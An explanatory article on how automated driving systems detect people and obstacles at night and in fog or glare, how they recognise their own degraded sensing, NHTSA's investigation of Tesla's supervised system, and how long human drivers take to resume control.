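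Thermal cameras record the infrared radiation that every object gives off, with a wavelength of about 0.01 mm, so they need neither daylight nor headlamps. The total radiation rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so a coat whose surface is at 25 °C gives off about 23 per cent more than a road at 10 °C. On a cold night, a pedestrian stands out clearly whatever the colour of the coat, and oncoming headlamps barely show in the image.

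Thermal cameras cannot distinguish a person from the road by heat when both are equally warm, as may happen on a hot evening. A fallen tyre at the same temperature as the road is hard to detect in any season. Thermal cameras also have fewer pixels than ordinary ones, cannot read traffic lights, and must be mounted outside the car because window glass blocks the infrared they detect. They are useful for finding people and animals at night, but the car still needs its other sensors.

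### Night tests of automatic braking

Most public test results on darkness concern automatic emergency braking, which is a Level 0 feature and not a driving system. Engineers design it to brake late to avoid false alarms. A system that drives continuously can slow down much earlier, and a robotaxi may have quite different sensors. The tests are still useful because they measure how well production cars detect people in the dark.

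The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, compared nearly 1,500 police-reported crashes of cars with and without automatic pedestrian braking. In IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022), the feature reduced the odds of hitting a pedestrian by 32 per cent in daylight and 33 per cent under artificial light, but made no difference on unlit roads at night. The cars dated from 2017 to 2020, and the breakdown by lighting is based on fewer than 650 crashes.

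IIHS also drove eight small SUVs at a dummy on a dark track. Seven generally did worse than in daylight, more so with low beams than with high beams. The eighth, a Volkswagen Taos that used only radar, did as well in the dark as in daylight, but it was the worst of the eight in daylight. The two best cars at night combined a camera with radar. Three others with the same combination did about as well as the two with cameras alone, so adding radar did not guarantee a better result, and good headlamps did not guarantee one either.

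Newer cars are better at avoiding pedestrians in the dark. For *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), the American motoring association AAA repeated a 2019 test with the latest versions of the same four models. Each car drove at 40 km/h on low beams, without street lighting, towards an adult dummy that crossed its path at walking speed. In 2019, all four models hit the dummy in every run without braking. The new versions avoided it in 12 of 20 runs.

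| Car | Avoided the dummy | Braked but hit it | Did not brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Honda Accord | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2025 Toyota Camry | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 Chevrolet Malibu | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2025 Tesla Model 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

A car needs about 15 metres to stop from 40 km/h, well within the reach of low beams, so insufficient headlamp light is unlikely to explain all the failures. The same Accord stopped in time in all five daytime runs.

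The Tesla's result also depended partly on the test driver, who released the accelerator within half a second of the collision warning. The warning came about 25 metres from the dummy, but the car did not brake automatically until it was about 3 metres away. AAA's distances and times imply that the car had already slowed to about 30 km/h by then, probably because an electric car slows noticeably when the driver releases the accelerator. It stopped less than half a metre from the dummy. If the driver had ignored the warning, the car might well have hit the dummy more often.

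Clothing that makes pedestrians easier for drivers to see can make them harder for crash prevention systems to detect. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes tests of three 2023 models at 25 mph (40 km/h), with no road lighting and with two levels of light on the crossing. A photograph in Autobody News' *Pedestrian Safety Gear Fails to Aid Automated Crash Prevention* shows the test dummy's four outfits: white clothes, black clothes, black clothes with reflective strips, and black trousers with a highly reflective jacket. The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84 per cent of runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88 per cent, while the Subaru Forester avoided it in all but one, according to Zino, in *High-Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems*. Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed at all when the dummy wore reflective strips.

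AAA found the same weakness in another Honda, the Accord, which did not brake in any of five night runs when the dummy wore a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material. The outfit made no difference by day. The Camry avoided the dummy every time in either outfit.

A likely explanation is that reflective strips reflect enough headlamp light to saturate the pixels, while the cloth between them is too dark to distinguish from image noise. The network then receives a few bright bars instead of the outline of a person. Human drivers can still recognise a person by the way the bars move. The Forester's success suggests that the problem is not inherent in cameras, since Subaru's system uses two cameras and no radar. Training on pictures of people in reflective clothing would be an obvious remedy, and road workers have the most to gain.

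### Sensors modelled on the eye

Human eyes adapt to light partly in the retina, so one area of it can become less sensitive while another stays sensitive. An ordinary camera usually uses one exposure for the whole picture, or takes a few pictures in a row at different exposures.

In June 2026, researchers at Penn State reported a light sensor that imitates how the eye adapts to light and dark. In *How can self-driving cars see better?*, DeGeurin (2026) describes it as about the size of a grain of sand. The sensor is a photomemristor, an electronic component whose response to light depends on the light it received earlier. In the researchers' tests, it adjusted between bright and dark surroundings faster than current methods.

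A camera that adjusted faster to changes in light would be useful at a tunnel exit. If a camera takes a third of a second to settle on a new exposure, a car at 110 km/h travels 10 metres before the picture is clear. But the photomemristor is only a component, and carmakers need a camera with millions of pixels that survives years of heat and vibration. Faster adjustment also doesn't add light, so it would do little to help the camera detect a grey animal on an unlit road.

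Event cameras, an older design based on the retina, are closer to practical use. Each pixel independently sends a signal only when its brightness changes by a set proportion. These cameras work well in extreme contrast and blur very little. But a stationary object directly ahead of a slowly moving car triggers few signals because its image changes only slightly, so engineers usually pair an event camera with an ordinary one.

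### Photon counting and grey kittens

Tesla says it has solved glare with its existing cameras. On a call with investors in April 2025, it said it had developed a breakthrough in "direct photon-counting" that eliminates the degradation its cameras suffer in glare. The regulator NHTSA mentioned this claim in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (March 2026) and wrote that it did not have information on when Tesla had deployed the update or which vehicles had it.

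All digital cameras count photons in a sense, but Tesla appears to use the phrase to mean that its neural network works on the raw sensor counts instead of a finished picture. The usual processing makes pictures look natural to people and may reduce 4,096 levels of brightness to 256. A faint car in sun glare can get lost in that step, so skipping it could help quite a lot. The washed-out footage from the fatal crash could therefore look worse than the data the system had.

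The word "eliminates" is too strong, though. A saturated pixel gives the same raw count however much more light reaches it, and the extra shot noise from the veil of scattered light remains in the data however the software reads them. To support even a weaker claim, Tesla would have to publish detection rates for the same scenes with and without glare, before and after the update.

In early October 2026, Tesla extended the hours of its Austin robotaxi service from 10 pm to 11 pm, and Musk wrote on X that its main remaining task was to keep the cars from hitting pets that are hard to see after dark, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac". Potter reports that Musk claimed in the same week that ordinary cameras see very well in the dark when the AI counts photons.

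Both remarks can be true, because raw counts preserve what little contrast there is, but a small animal almost the same shade as the road is still indistinguishable from noise a few tens of metres away. Human drivers would often miss it too.

OKDIARIO points out that Musk did not say whether the 11 pm limit depended on this work, and that he mentioned no animal that a robotaxi had hit. Some news reports have read more into his post, and Potter treats pets as the reason the service closes at night. Darkness alone can't explain the limit, because in October the sun sets in Austin soon after 7 pm and the cars keep running for almost four more hours.

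The Austin service is driverless, while NHTSA's investigation concerns Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which has a driver at the wheel. Both rely on cameras alone, but evidence from one cannot establish how well the other performs at night. Tesla's published averages cannot establish this either. *Article 39*, Tesla's page of safety data on the supervised system, states that the fleet-wide comparisons do not control for time of day or lighting. Drivers may use the system mostly by day and drive dark country roads themselves, which would make it look safer than it is. Tesla also ran tests on fixed routes in six European cities and separated the results by day, night and twilight. This is a better method, but city streets are usually lit.

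## Whether the system notices that it cannot see

A system with a poor view of the road can still keep people safe by slowing down, warning the driver or stopping, as long as it detects how poor the view is. Degradation detection is a system's check of whether its own sensing has become too poor to rely on. This is a separate task from detecting objects, and software that does one well may do the other badly.

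### Two reasons for an empty list

Object detection software lists the objects it finds, such as a car 62 metres ahead in the same lane. An empty list can mean either an empty road or a lorry beyond the camera's range.

To tell a clear road from one it cannot see, the software needs to estimate how far away it could currently detect a lorry. The planner can then treat the road as clear up to that distance and unknown beyond it, and choose a speed from which the car can stop in time. If the software still assumes its clear-weather range in fog, the planner will not account for the shorter range when it sets the speed.

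A cruder check reports only whether sensing is good enough. That is enough to trigger an alarm, but the planner can't use it to calculate a safe speed.

### Blocked, saturated or looking into fog

Mud on a lens is fairly easy to detect because it stays in the same place in the picture while the scene moves past. Software can mark patches that remain blurred and unchanged, but it needs a few seconds of movement to do so. A clear sky also changes very little, so the check works best in the parts of the picture that normally contain road and traffic. A dirty lidar cover produces strong echoes from very close range and few from further away.

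Software can detect glare by counting the pixels that have reached their maximum value. Their position matters more than their number, because a patch of glare that is harmless in the sky could hide a car on the road. A car 60 metres ahead covers about 2,700 pixels, only 0.05 per cent of a five-megapixel picture, so a patch just large enough to hide it would hardly change the total.

In fog, the lens may be clean and no pixel saturated, so the software has to estimate visibility from the scene itself. One way is to follow an object as the car approaches it. Contrast falls exponentially with distance, so two measurements give the fog's extinction coefficient, β:

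β = ln(C₂ ÷ C₁) ÷ (d₁ − d₂)

Here C₁ is the contrast at the greater distance, d₁, and C₂ is the contrast at the smaller distance, d₂. If a road sign has a contrast of 0.10 at 60 metres and 0.25 at 30 metres, β is about 0.031 per metre and the visibility distance is about 98 metres. A car at 110 km/h covers the 30 metres between the two measurements in about a second. The formula assumes that the fog is even, so it overestimates the visibility distance if the fog thickens beyond the sign. The method also needs a sign or similar object to track.

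A neural network can also learn to recognise poor pictures directly, as Park and colleagues' software did when it rated the camera's reliability. Such ratings could trigger an alarm, but someone has to collect and label examples of each condition first.

### Comparing the view with something else

A second sensor can reveal that the first one has failed. If the radar reports a vehicle 80 metres ahead in the lane and the camera does not, at least one of them is wrong. Frequent disagreements in fog suggest that the camera is degraded, although a bridge or a sign can cause a similar disagreement on a clear day. On an empty road, comparing the sensors cannot reveal a degraded camera, because there is no vehicle for it to miss.

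Comparing sensors is also less reliable when they fail in the same conditions. If a camera and a lidar both miss a lorry in thick fog, comparing them will not reveal the error. A car with only cameras can compare their images, which helps to find mud on one lens but does little to detect fog in front of all of them.

A detailed map offers a different check, because it lists objects that should be visible. If a camera normally recognises 95 per cent of mapped signs from 80 metres away, it will miss three in a row by chance only about once in 8,000 attempts, assuming the misses are independent. Three consecutive misses are strong evidence of poor visibility, unless someone has removed the signs. But if the signs are 200 metres apart, a car at 110 km/h needs 13 seconds to get from the first to the third, and it may already be deep in fog by then. Lane lines provide a quicker check because they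 are continuous, but this method can't distinguish worn or wet lines from fog.

Some degradation is predictable. The position of the sun depends only on the place, date and time, so a car can calculate that it will turn into a low sun at the next junction, although clouds or hills may block the glare. A weather service can forecast fog in a valley, but not which 200 metres of road it will cover. Dust from a passing lorry or a ploughed field is harder still to predict.

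### Confident about the wrong picture

It may seem simpler to use the confidence scores that object detectors already produce. Many networks calculate a raw score for each category and convert the scores into shares that add up to 1. With only two categories, vehicle and background, the conversion is:

confidence in background = exp(b) ÷ (exp(b) + exp(v))

If a network's raw scores are 4 for background and 1 for vehicle, its confidence in background is 95 per cent. If an unusual picture doubles both scores, to 8 and 2, the confidence rises to 99.8 per cent, although the evidence for background is no stronger.

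The formula does not account for how closely the picture resembles the training pictures. The network has to divide its confidence between the categories it knows, and none of them means "too foggy to tell". Training rewards high confidence in the right answer on familiar pictures but does little to constrain the scores for unfamiliar ones. A patch of fog can resemble a plain grey sky or bare road, which the network has learned to label confidently as background.

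Detectors also usually discard any detection below a minimum confidence, so a detection of a faint lorry that scores 0.15 may never reach the planner. The remaining detections can all have high scores, and their average does not reflect the discarded one.

Engineers can adjust a network's confidence scores so that answers given with 90 per cent confidence are right about 90 per cent of the time, but this holds only in conditions similar to those they tested. Another method runs the same network repeatedly with random parts switched off and measures how much the answers vary. Vassilev and colleagues point out that such methods often need too much computing to run in real time. They compared several different networks instead, because networks that agree on familiar pictures may disagree on strange ones.

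### Five detectors and one stop sign

In the stop-sign tests described earlier, Vassilev and colleagues used the standard deviation of the five detectors' confidence scores as a proxy for uncertainty. They counted any score below 0.20 as zero. A simulated car approached the sign at 30 mph, and the average score had to reach 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres away, its stopping distance on a dry road. The average also had to stay above 0.75 from then on, because a sudden drop could make the car stop braking.

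The first set of tests covered 972 situations, combining three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of obstruction. A second set of 1,056 used harsher weather and more obstructions, such as bushes and graffiti. The detectors passed in a significant portion of the situations. The confidence of one detector, YOLOv8, fell as the fog thickened, at every level of obstruction. Its results varied more as the fog approached its thickest setting and the sun dropped below the horizon. A few drives with a real car showed a similar decline.

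The disagreement measure has a serious weakness for detecting degradation. The scores in this table are invented, but the arithmetic follows the researchers' method.

| What the detectors do | Scores | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All detect the sign | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0 |
| One misses it | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Three miss it | 0.9, 0.9, 0, 0, 0 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
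| All miss it | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

Disagreement is greatest when some detectors have found the sign and others have not. If the fog hides the sign from all five, they agree perfectly, as they would on a road without one. The researchers could count an average of zero as a failure because they knew every scene had a sign, but a car on the road does not have that information.

The five networks were also trained on the same collection of photographs, so they may miss the same things. The method is a good way to find out, before a car goes on sale, which conditions its detectors handle badly. As an alarm on the road, it would probably go off late, because at least one detector has to pick something up first.

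### What a false alarm costs

A degradation detector can miss poor visibility or raise an alarm when visibility is good. Adjusting its threshold to reduce one kind of error increases the other. Poor visibility is rare, so even a small false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real ones.

Suppose visibility is dangerously poor for 100 minutes out of 50,000 minutes of driving (about 830 hours). A sensitive detector might catch 95 per cent of the poor minutes and raise a false alarm in 1 per cent of the good ones. A less sensitive one might catch 70 per cent of the poor minutes and raise a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of the good ones.

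| Detector | Poor minutes caught | Poor minutes missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 95 | 5 | 499 | 84% |
| Strict | 70 | 30 | 50 | 42% |

The better choice depends on what happens after an alarm. In a car with driver assistance, a driver who has heard five false alarms for every real one will probably start to ignore them all. In conditional automation, each false alarm needlessly interrupts someone who may be reading a book. A false alarm might make a robotaxi brake or stop on a busy road.

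Checking later pictures before raising the alarm also reduces false alarms, but the car keeps moving during the delay. If the system requires two seconds of poor pictures, a car at 110 km/h travels another 61 metres before the alarm.

It seems better for a system to have a separate threshold for each response than one threshold for all of them. It could slow down slightly at the first sign of fog, since slowing by mistake would add only a few seconds to the trip, and sound the chime or stop only on stronger evidence.

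### The investigation of Tesla's supervised system

The most detailed public evidence of how well cars on sale detect degraded visibility comes from NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024 after four crashes in which the system was in use when the car entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another injured someone. The evaluation covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

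NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01*, sent in November 2024, defined the alleged defect broadly, as a failure to fully detect or respond appropriately to reduced visibility. It also suggested that drivers might not know they were responsible for deciding where and when the system was suitable. By March 2026, NHTSA had narrowed the allegation to the system's degradation detection.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles that have the system. The number of crashes had risen to nine, still with one death, and the agency planned to examine six more recent incidents. An engineering analysis is required before the agency can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*, a Reuters report. NHTSA can still close the case without finding a defect.

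NHTSA wrote that in the crashes it had reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras or gave no alert "until immediately before the crash occurred". Tesla's replies revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, again with missing or late warnings. In each of these, the system also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. When the system detects neither the vehicle ahead nor the problem with its cameras in time, an attentive driver is the only protection.

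Tesla introduced its degradation detection system in mid-2021, when it began to remove radar from its cars. It started work on an update on 28 June 2024, a day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023 to NHTSA. By Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it. This does not mean the update would have prevented those three crashes, because an earlier warning could still have come too late. The analysis also implies that Tesla did not expect the update to make a difference in the other six. In March 2026, NHTSA still had no information on when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

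The count of nine may be too low. Tesla described gaps in its data and labelling that kept it from consistently identifying all crashes, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. As part of a separate audit, NHTSA says in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) that Tesla submitted numerous crash reports several months or more after the crashes.

Even a complete count would not show whether the system is more dangerous than a human driver in fog or glare. The comparison would also require the distance driven in those conditions with and without the system. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not for a breakdown by visibility.

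### The questions of July 2026

In its letter of 2 July 2026, NHTSA asks Tesla how long the system takes to recognise fog or another obscurity after it first comes into view, and how long it then takes to decide whether to stay on or disengage. It also asks how long the system takes to alert the driver after first detecting the problem, and how long after the alert it disengages.

These intervals determine how much time the driver has left. If a fog bank becomes visible from 150 metres away, a car travelling at 110 km/h will reach it in 4.9 seconds. If the system needs two seconds to recognise the fog and another second to issue an alert, the driver has 1.9 seconds, or 58 metres, to respond before the car enters it.

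NHTSA also asks how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. An engineer could use those distances to calculate the highest safe speed in each condition and check whether the cars stayed below it.

NHTSA also asks for the thresholds and the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms and missed detections for two versions of the detector, which Tesla calls "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". It asks how many pictures of fog, glare and dust Tesla used to train and test them, and whether changes intended to reduce needless braking caused the system to miss more real hazards.

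In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asks Tesla why it made the change and whether it studied the effect on drivers. A driver who is watching the road, as driver assistance requires, could easily miss a silent yellow message on a screen, though removing the chime would make sense if the old alert had sounded too often for no reason.

The letter distinguishes conditions that wipers or headlamps may clear from those that the car cannot clear, as NHTSA had already done in 2024. The case concerns glare, fog and dust, which belong to the second group, so citing it as evidence that Tesla's system fails on an ordinary wet night would be a stretch.

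In the best-known request, NHTSA asks Tesla for messages, test records and technical reports related to "Radar Saves Us", an internal document that the company had submitted during the preliminary evaluation. NHTSA writes that the document appears particularly relevant to design changes in degradation detection and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a vision-only system.

The title suggests that someone at Tesla thought radar was preventing crashes or detection failures, which would be awkward for the company in the dispute over camera-only driving. That is a good reason for the regulator to ask questions, but the title is weak evidence of anything else. The document is not public, and the title does not show how many cases it covers, how good its evidence is or whether later software solved the problem.

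### Tesla's position and what has happened since

Tesla says drivers must pay attention and intervene when necessary, KSL reports. It has also pointed to technical improvements such as photon counting. The company did not immediately respond to Reuters about the upgrade.

Most of Tesla's detailed reply to NHTSA is secret. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) asked the agency to withhold the marked parts of the company's first response. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that a later reply has no public version. Companies often protect technical information this way, but as a result outsiders know Tesla's analysis of the crashes mainly from NHTSA's short summaries.

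A person can see a fog bank through the windscreen without an alert, which gives some support to the argument that the driver is responsible. That argument is weaker if Tesla encourages drivers to expect the system to cope. NHTSA asks Tesla to justify public statements including a post that the supervised system "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk replied to someone who had said that the system struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, writing that it "can operate in all conditions". Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, had earlier questioned Tesla about its promise that an update would "reduce the need for driver attention".

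Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer the July letter. If it did not answer fully, this could cost it up to $27,874 a day, capped at about $139 million, according to Electrek (2026). News outlets have since reported no public reply, recall or closure of the case, though Tesla may have replied confidentially, as it did before.

Sözcü's *Tesla yeni yazılımını tanıttı*, a Turkish newspaper report, cites Tesla's claim that version 15 of its supervised system adapts better to bad weather. The update also makes attention monitoring less strict in the faster driving profiles and adds a quiet mode with fewer visual and audible notifications. Better adaptation to weather could mean that drivers have to step in less often. But if the system still misses a fog bank or a patch of glare, looser monitoring makes it more likely that the driver will miss it too.

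## Handing control back to the person in the seat

In many cars, when the system detects that fog or glare has degraded its sensing, it hands the driving over to a person. Whether this makes the car safer depends on what the person was doing, how much warning they get and how difficult the road is at that moment.

### Three different events

Researchers and journalists use "takeover" for three different events, and a response time measured in one can be badly misleading when applied to another.

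With driver assistance, a person who is watching the road may step in without a prompt, for example by braking for fog ahead before the system gives an alert. If they really are watching, they should respond about as quickly as in an ordinary car.

With conditional automation, the person who answers a takeover request may have been reading or watching a film. The car is still under control when the request sounds, so the time budget for taking over starts in a fairly safe situation.

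Either kind of system can also fail without giving an alert. It might lose a lane line and begin to drift, so the person has to notice the problem from the car's movement or the view ahead. In the Tesla crashes that NHTSA is investigating, the alerts came very late or not at all.

### From looking up to steady steering

Suppose a person is reading on a phone when the takeover request sounds. Before they can act, they have to look up and work out how fast the car is going, where the lane runs and whether another vehicle is alongside. They also have to decide whether to brake or steer, put the phone down, and move their hands and feet to the controls.

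Some of these steps overlap, and the physical ones are surprisingly slow. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which drivers took longer to move their arms back to the controls than to notice and process the takeover request.

Most researchers measure takeover time up to the driver's first deliberate action. According to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles by Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), this is generally turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10 per cent. A driver can do either before noticing a lorry in the next lane, so researchers need other measures to judge how well the person drives, such as how hard they brake or how close the car comes to an obstacle. A short takeover time can even be a bad sign.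 In several of the experiments that Zhang and colleagues discuss, drivers with little time or a high mental workload responded quickly but braked or steered sharply.

Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, measured how long steering takes to settle after a driver takes back control. They analysed the driving of 37 people in a moving-base simulator at the University of Leeds, on a motorway with a 70 mph limit. On one drive, the automation switched off every six minutes. On another, it switched off when the driver had looked away from the centre of the road for at least 10 seconds. On both drives, it came back on after about a minute.

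For the first 10 seconds, the drivers made few steering corrections. They then overcorrected for another 10 to 15 seconds, and their steering became steady only after 35 to 40 seconds. At 70 mph, a car travels about 1.25 km in 40 seconds. Drivers steered better when the switch-off was predictable. When the automation switched off because they had looked away, their gaze kept wandering for up to 40 seconds.

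The results show that a person who has officially taken over after three seconds is still driving worse than they will half a minute later. They may still be able to avoid a crash during the first 40 seconds, because someone whose steering is uneven can brake for a stopped lorry.

### How long people take

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied non-emergency handovers. In a simulator, 26 drivers read a newspaper or monitored the system until the car prompted them to take control. According to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), the drivers were travelling at 70 mph and needed 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to take over, or about 60 to 800 metres of road. Drivers who were reading took longer, and their times varied more.

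The two researchers also reviewed 25 earlier studies, in which drivers had an average of 6.4 seconds to take over and took an average of 3.0 seconds. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary of that review, drivers took an average of 1.1 seconds when they had 3 seconds, and 3.0 seconds when they had 7. Drivers take longer when they have more time, so the fast responses in emergency experiments don't show how long a comfortable handover takes. Eriksson warns that if designers allow only about seven seconds for a routine handover, drivers may swerve, change lanes suddenly or brake harshly.

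Zhang and colleagues combined the results of 129 experiments involving 4,556 participants. The 520 average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. The researchers then compared conditions within the same experiment to find what makes drivers take over faster or slower.

| Change in conditions | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s |
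| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed before the request* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby* | +0.49 s |
| Visual task without a device in the hand | +0.29 s |
| Driver can anticipate the request* | −0.54 s |
| A takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal only* | −1.41 s |

Each effect marked with an asterisk comes from five or fewer experiments. Age had no consistent effect, perhaps because older drivers compensate for slower reactions by being more cautious.

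Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model in which the effects multiply. Its starting point is a person using conditional automation who is doing a visual task with free hands and hears an urgent request on a road without relevant traffic. The model predicts an average of 2.15 seconds. If the person is holding a device, has other vehicles to consider and is under no time pressure, the prediction becomes:

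2.15 s × 1.26 × 1.20 × 1.59 ≈ 5.2 s

This is only an average, and the slowest drivers have the most effect on safety. Suppose takeover times have a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and follow a log-normal curve, which, like real data, has a long tail of slow responses. About 1 driver in 50 would then need more than 7 seconds, and about 1 in 370 would need more than 10. The experiments also understate this tail, because their averages leave out drivers who did not respond. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to set a safe time budget.

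Liang and colleagues suggest that a system should predict how long its driver will take and add a buffer:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

Across the published recommendations that allowed the calculation, takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer averaged 6.00 seconds, which add up to a time budget of about 8.7 seconds. Individual recommendations range from 5 to 15 seconds, and in one experiment older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. With a much longer budget, however, a person who looks up and finds nothing wrong may treat the request as a false alarm.

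### Failures without an alert

There is less evidence on silent failures. Only 34 of the 520 averages that Zhang and colleagues collected came from conditions without a takeover request. In those conditions, the researchers measured response time from an event in the driver's surroundings that called for a response, but a driver may see nothing striking when a system loses a lane line.

A person may also have less time than in an ordinary handover. Suppose a car is travelling at 110 km/h in the middle of its lane, with 0.8 metres to spare on each side as in the earlier example. On a straight road, if its heading is wrong by half a degree, it reaches the edge of the lane in about three seconds. In a bend it gets there much sooner. If the system loses the line at the start of the bend and the car goes straight on, it moves sideways from its proper path by about:

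y = x²/(2R)

Here x is the distance travelled and R is the bend's radius. On a bend with a radius of 500 metres, the car uses up its 0.8 metres after 28 metres, or 0.9 seconds. A driver who is watching with both hands on the wheel might correct this, but someone reading a phone almost certainly could not.

*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes two real crashes involving driver assistance. In October 2022, on a clear but poorly lit evening, a car steered itself onto a curved motorway exit without slowing down. The system then switched off without warning, and the car hit the guard rail. Two months later, on a lit road, another car hit a works vehicle in a construction zone, also without first warning its driver. Both drivers had relied too much on the system.

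Li and colleagues recreated these situations on a test track with two Level 2 cars. Both situations led to lane departures or missed obstacles. The cars sometimes gave other warnings, but neither ever issued a takeover request. The researchers conclude that drivers need at least 4.12 seconds' notice to brake for an obstacle and at least 1.87 seconds to correct the steering.

Members of the public would probably take longer than this to take over. The two test drivers were young and experienced, knew what would happen, and followed set rules about when to step in. Even their 1.87 seconds is twice the time available in the bend described above.

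### Bad visibility, and what simulators leave out

Bad weather probably makes almost every step of a takeover harder. A person who looks up into fog sees less and so needs longer to understand the scene, and harsh braking is more likely to cause a skid on a wet road. *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* (2025) notes that drivers need more time and effort to adapt at night, which may lengthen takeover times.

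Few good measurements exist of how large these effects are. Zhang and colleagues did not include weather or lighting among the 18 variables they analysed, so their average of 2.72 seconds can't be taken as an average for fog. They found that people respond about half a second sooner when they can anticipate the request, for example from the weather. Thickening fog might therefore help prepare a person who glances up now and then, but not one absorbed in a film.

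A 2026 simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, compared daylight with darkness. Darkness affected how drivers first detected hazards, particularly pedestrians approaching from the left, but not how they carried out their response. Most drivers responded early to hazards when driving manually but tended to react late when supervising the system. The study concerns driver assistance, where people are supposed to watch the road, so it doesn't show how someone who was reading would cope with a takeover request in the dark.

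Nearly all this research took place in simulators, and only 5 of the 129 experiments used a real car. People in a simulator know they can't get hurt, which could make them slower to respond than on a real road. They also know that a researcher is watching and that something will soon happen, which could make them faster. The second takeover in an experiment is typically a second faster than the first. In Eriksson and Stanton's experiment, a prompt came every 30 to 45 seconds, whereas the owner of a Level 3 car might go for weeks without one.

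Long-term tiredness, alcohol and habit are hard to reproduce in a simulator. Simulated fog can hide a lorry, but drivers may not feel the tyres begin to slide or worry about a car hitting them from behind.

Takeover times recorded in real cars can differ greatly from those in simulators. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, which took only 1.14 seconds on average. Those drivers were probably trained and waiting to intervene, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly a passenger reading a newspaper would respond. Simulators are more reliable for comparisons, such as whether holding a phone slows people down, than for exact times.

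### Ten seconds of warning in 100 metres of visibility

Suppose a system gives the driver 10 seconds to take over. At 100 km/h, the car travels 278 metres in that time. If visibility is 100 metres, the car reaches a stationary object 3.6 seconds after the object comes into view.

A person who takes over in 2.7 seconds has 0.9 seconds, or 25 metres, left. On wet asphalt, the car needs 98 metres to stop. A louder chime or a faster driver can't make up the difference. As with the fog bank at dusk, the system has to foresee the fog, slow down early or keep driving safely during the handover.

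The system must foresee the fog and issue the takeover request at least 278 metres before it begins. By day, a fog bank may be visible from much further away, but on an unlit road at night it may not be, and the system would then have to rely on a weather service or reports from other cars.

The car can gain time by slowing down. At 36 km/h, it takes 10 seconds to cover 100 metres. Braking gently to that speed from 100 km/h, at 2 m/s², takes about 170 metres and nine seconds, so the car has to start slowing before it enters the fog. On a motorway, 36 km/h may be dangerous if the traffic behind has not slowed.

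The most useful option is for the system to keep watching and braking until the person is ready. The system is then responsible for braking for an object that appears 100 metres ahead, and the person can still have 10 seconds to get ready. This table uses the stopping formula given earlier to show how much the delay before braking matters on wet asphalt with 100 metres of clear sight.

| Delay before the brakes act | Example | Highest safe speed |
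|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | System still in control | 94 km/h |
| 1.5 s | Driver already watching | 82 km/h |
| 2.7 s | Average takeover in experiments | 70 km/h |
| 5 s | Person holding a phone, no urgency | 52 km/h |
| 10 s | Slow responder | 32 km/h |

The first row assumes that the system can still detect an object at 100 metres. If fog has blinded its cameras and lidar, it can't protect the person during the handover. Conditional automation therefore needs some ability to drive in conditions its makers did not design it for, if only for the last few hundred metres. The table also shows that the car should be travelling more slowly by the end of the handover than it needed to under the system's control, because the person reacts more slowly than the computer.

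### The rules for takeover requests

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) is the main international rule for conditional automation on motorways. It covers Automated Lane Keeping Systems, which drive in place of the driver on motorway-type roads (Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency, *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*). The original version took effect in January 2021 and covered speeds up to 60 km/h. Amendments in force since January 2023 allow lane changes and speeds up to 130 km/h, and add provisions on the manoeuvre the vehicle makes when the driver does not respond (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2022).

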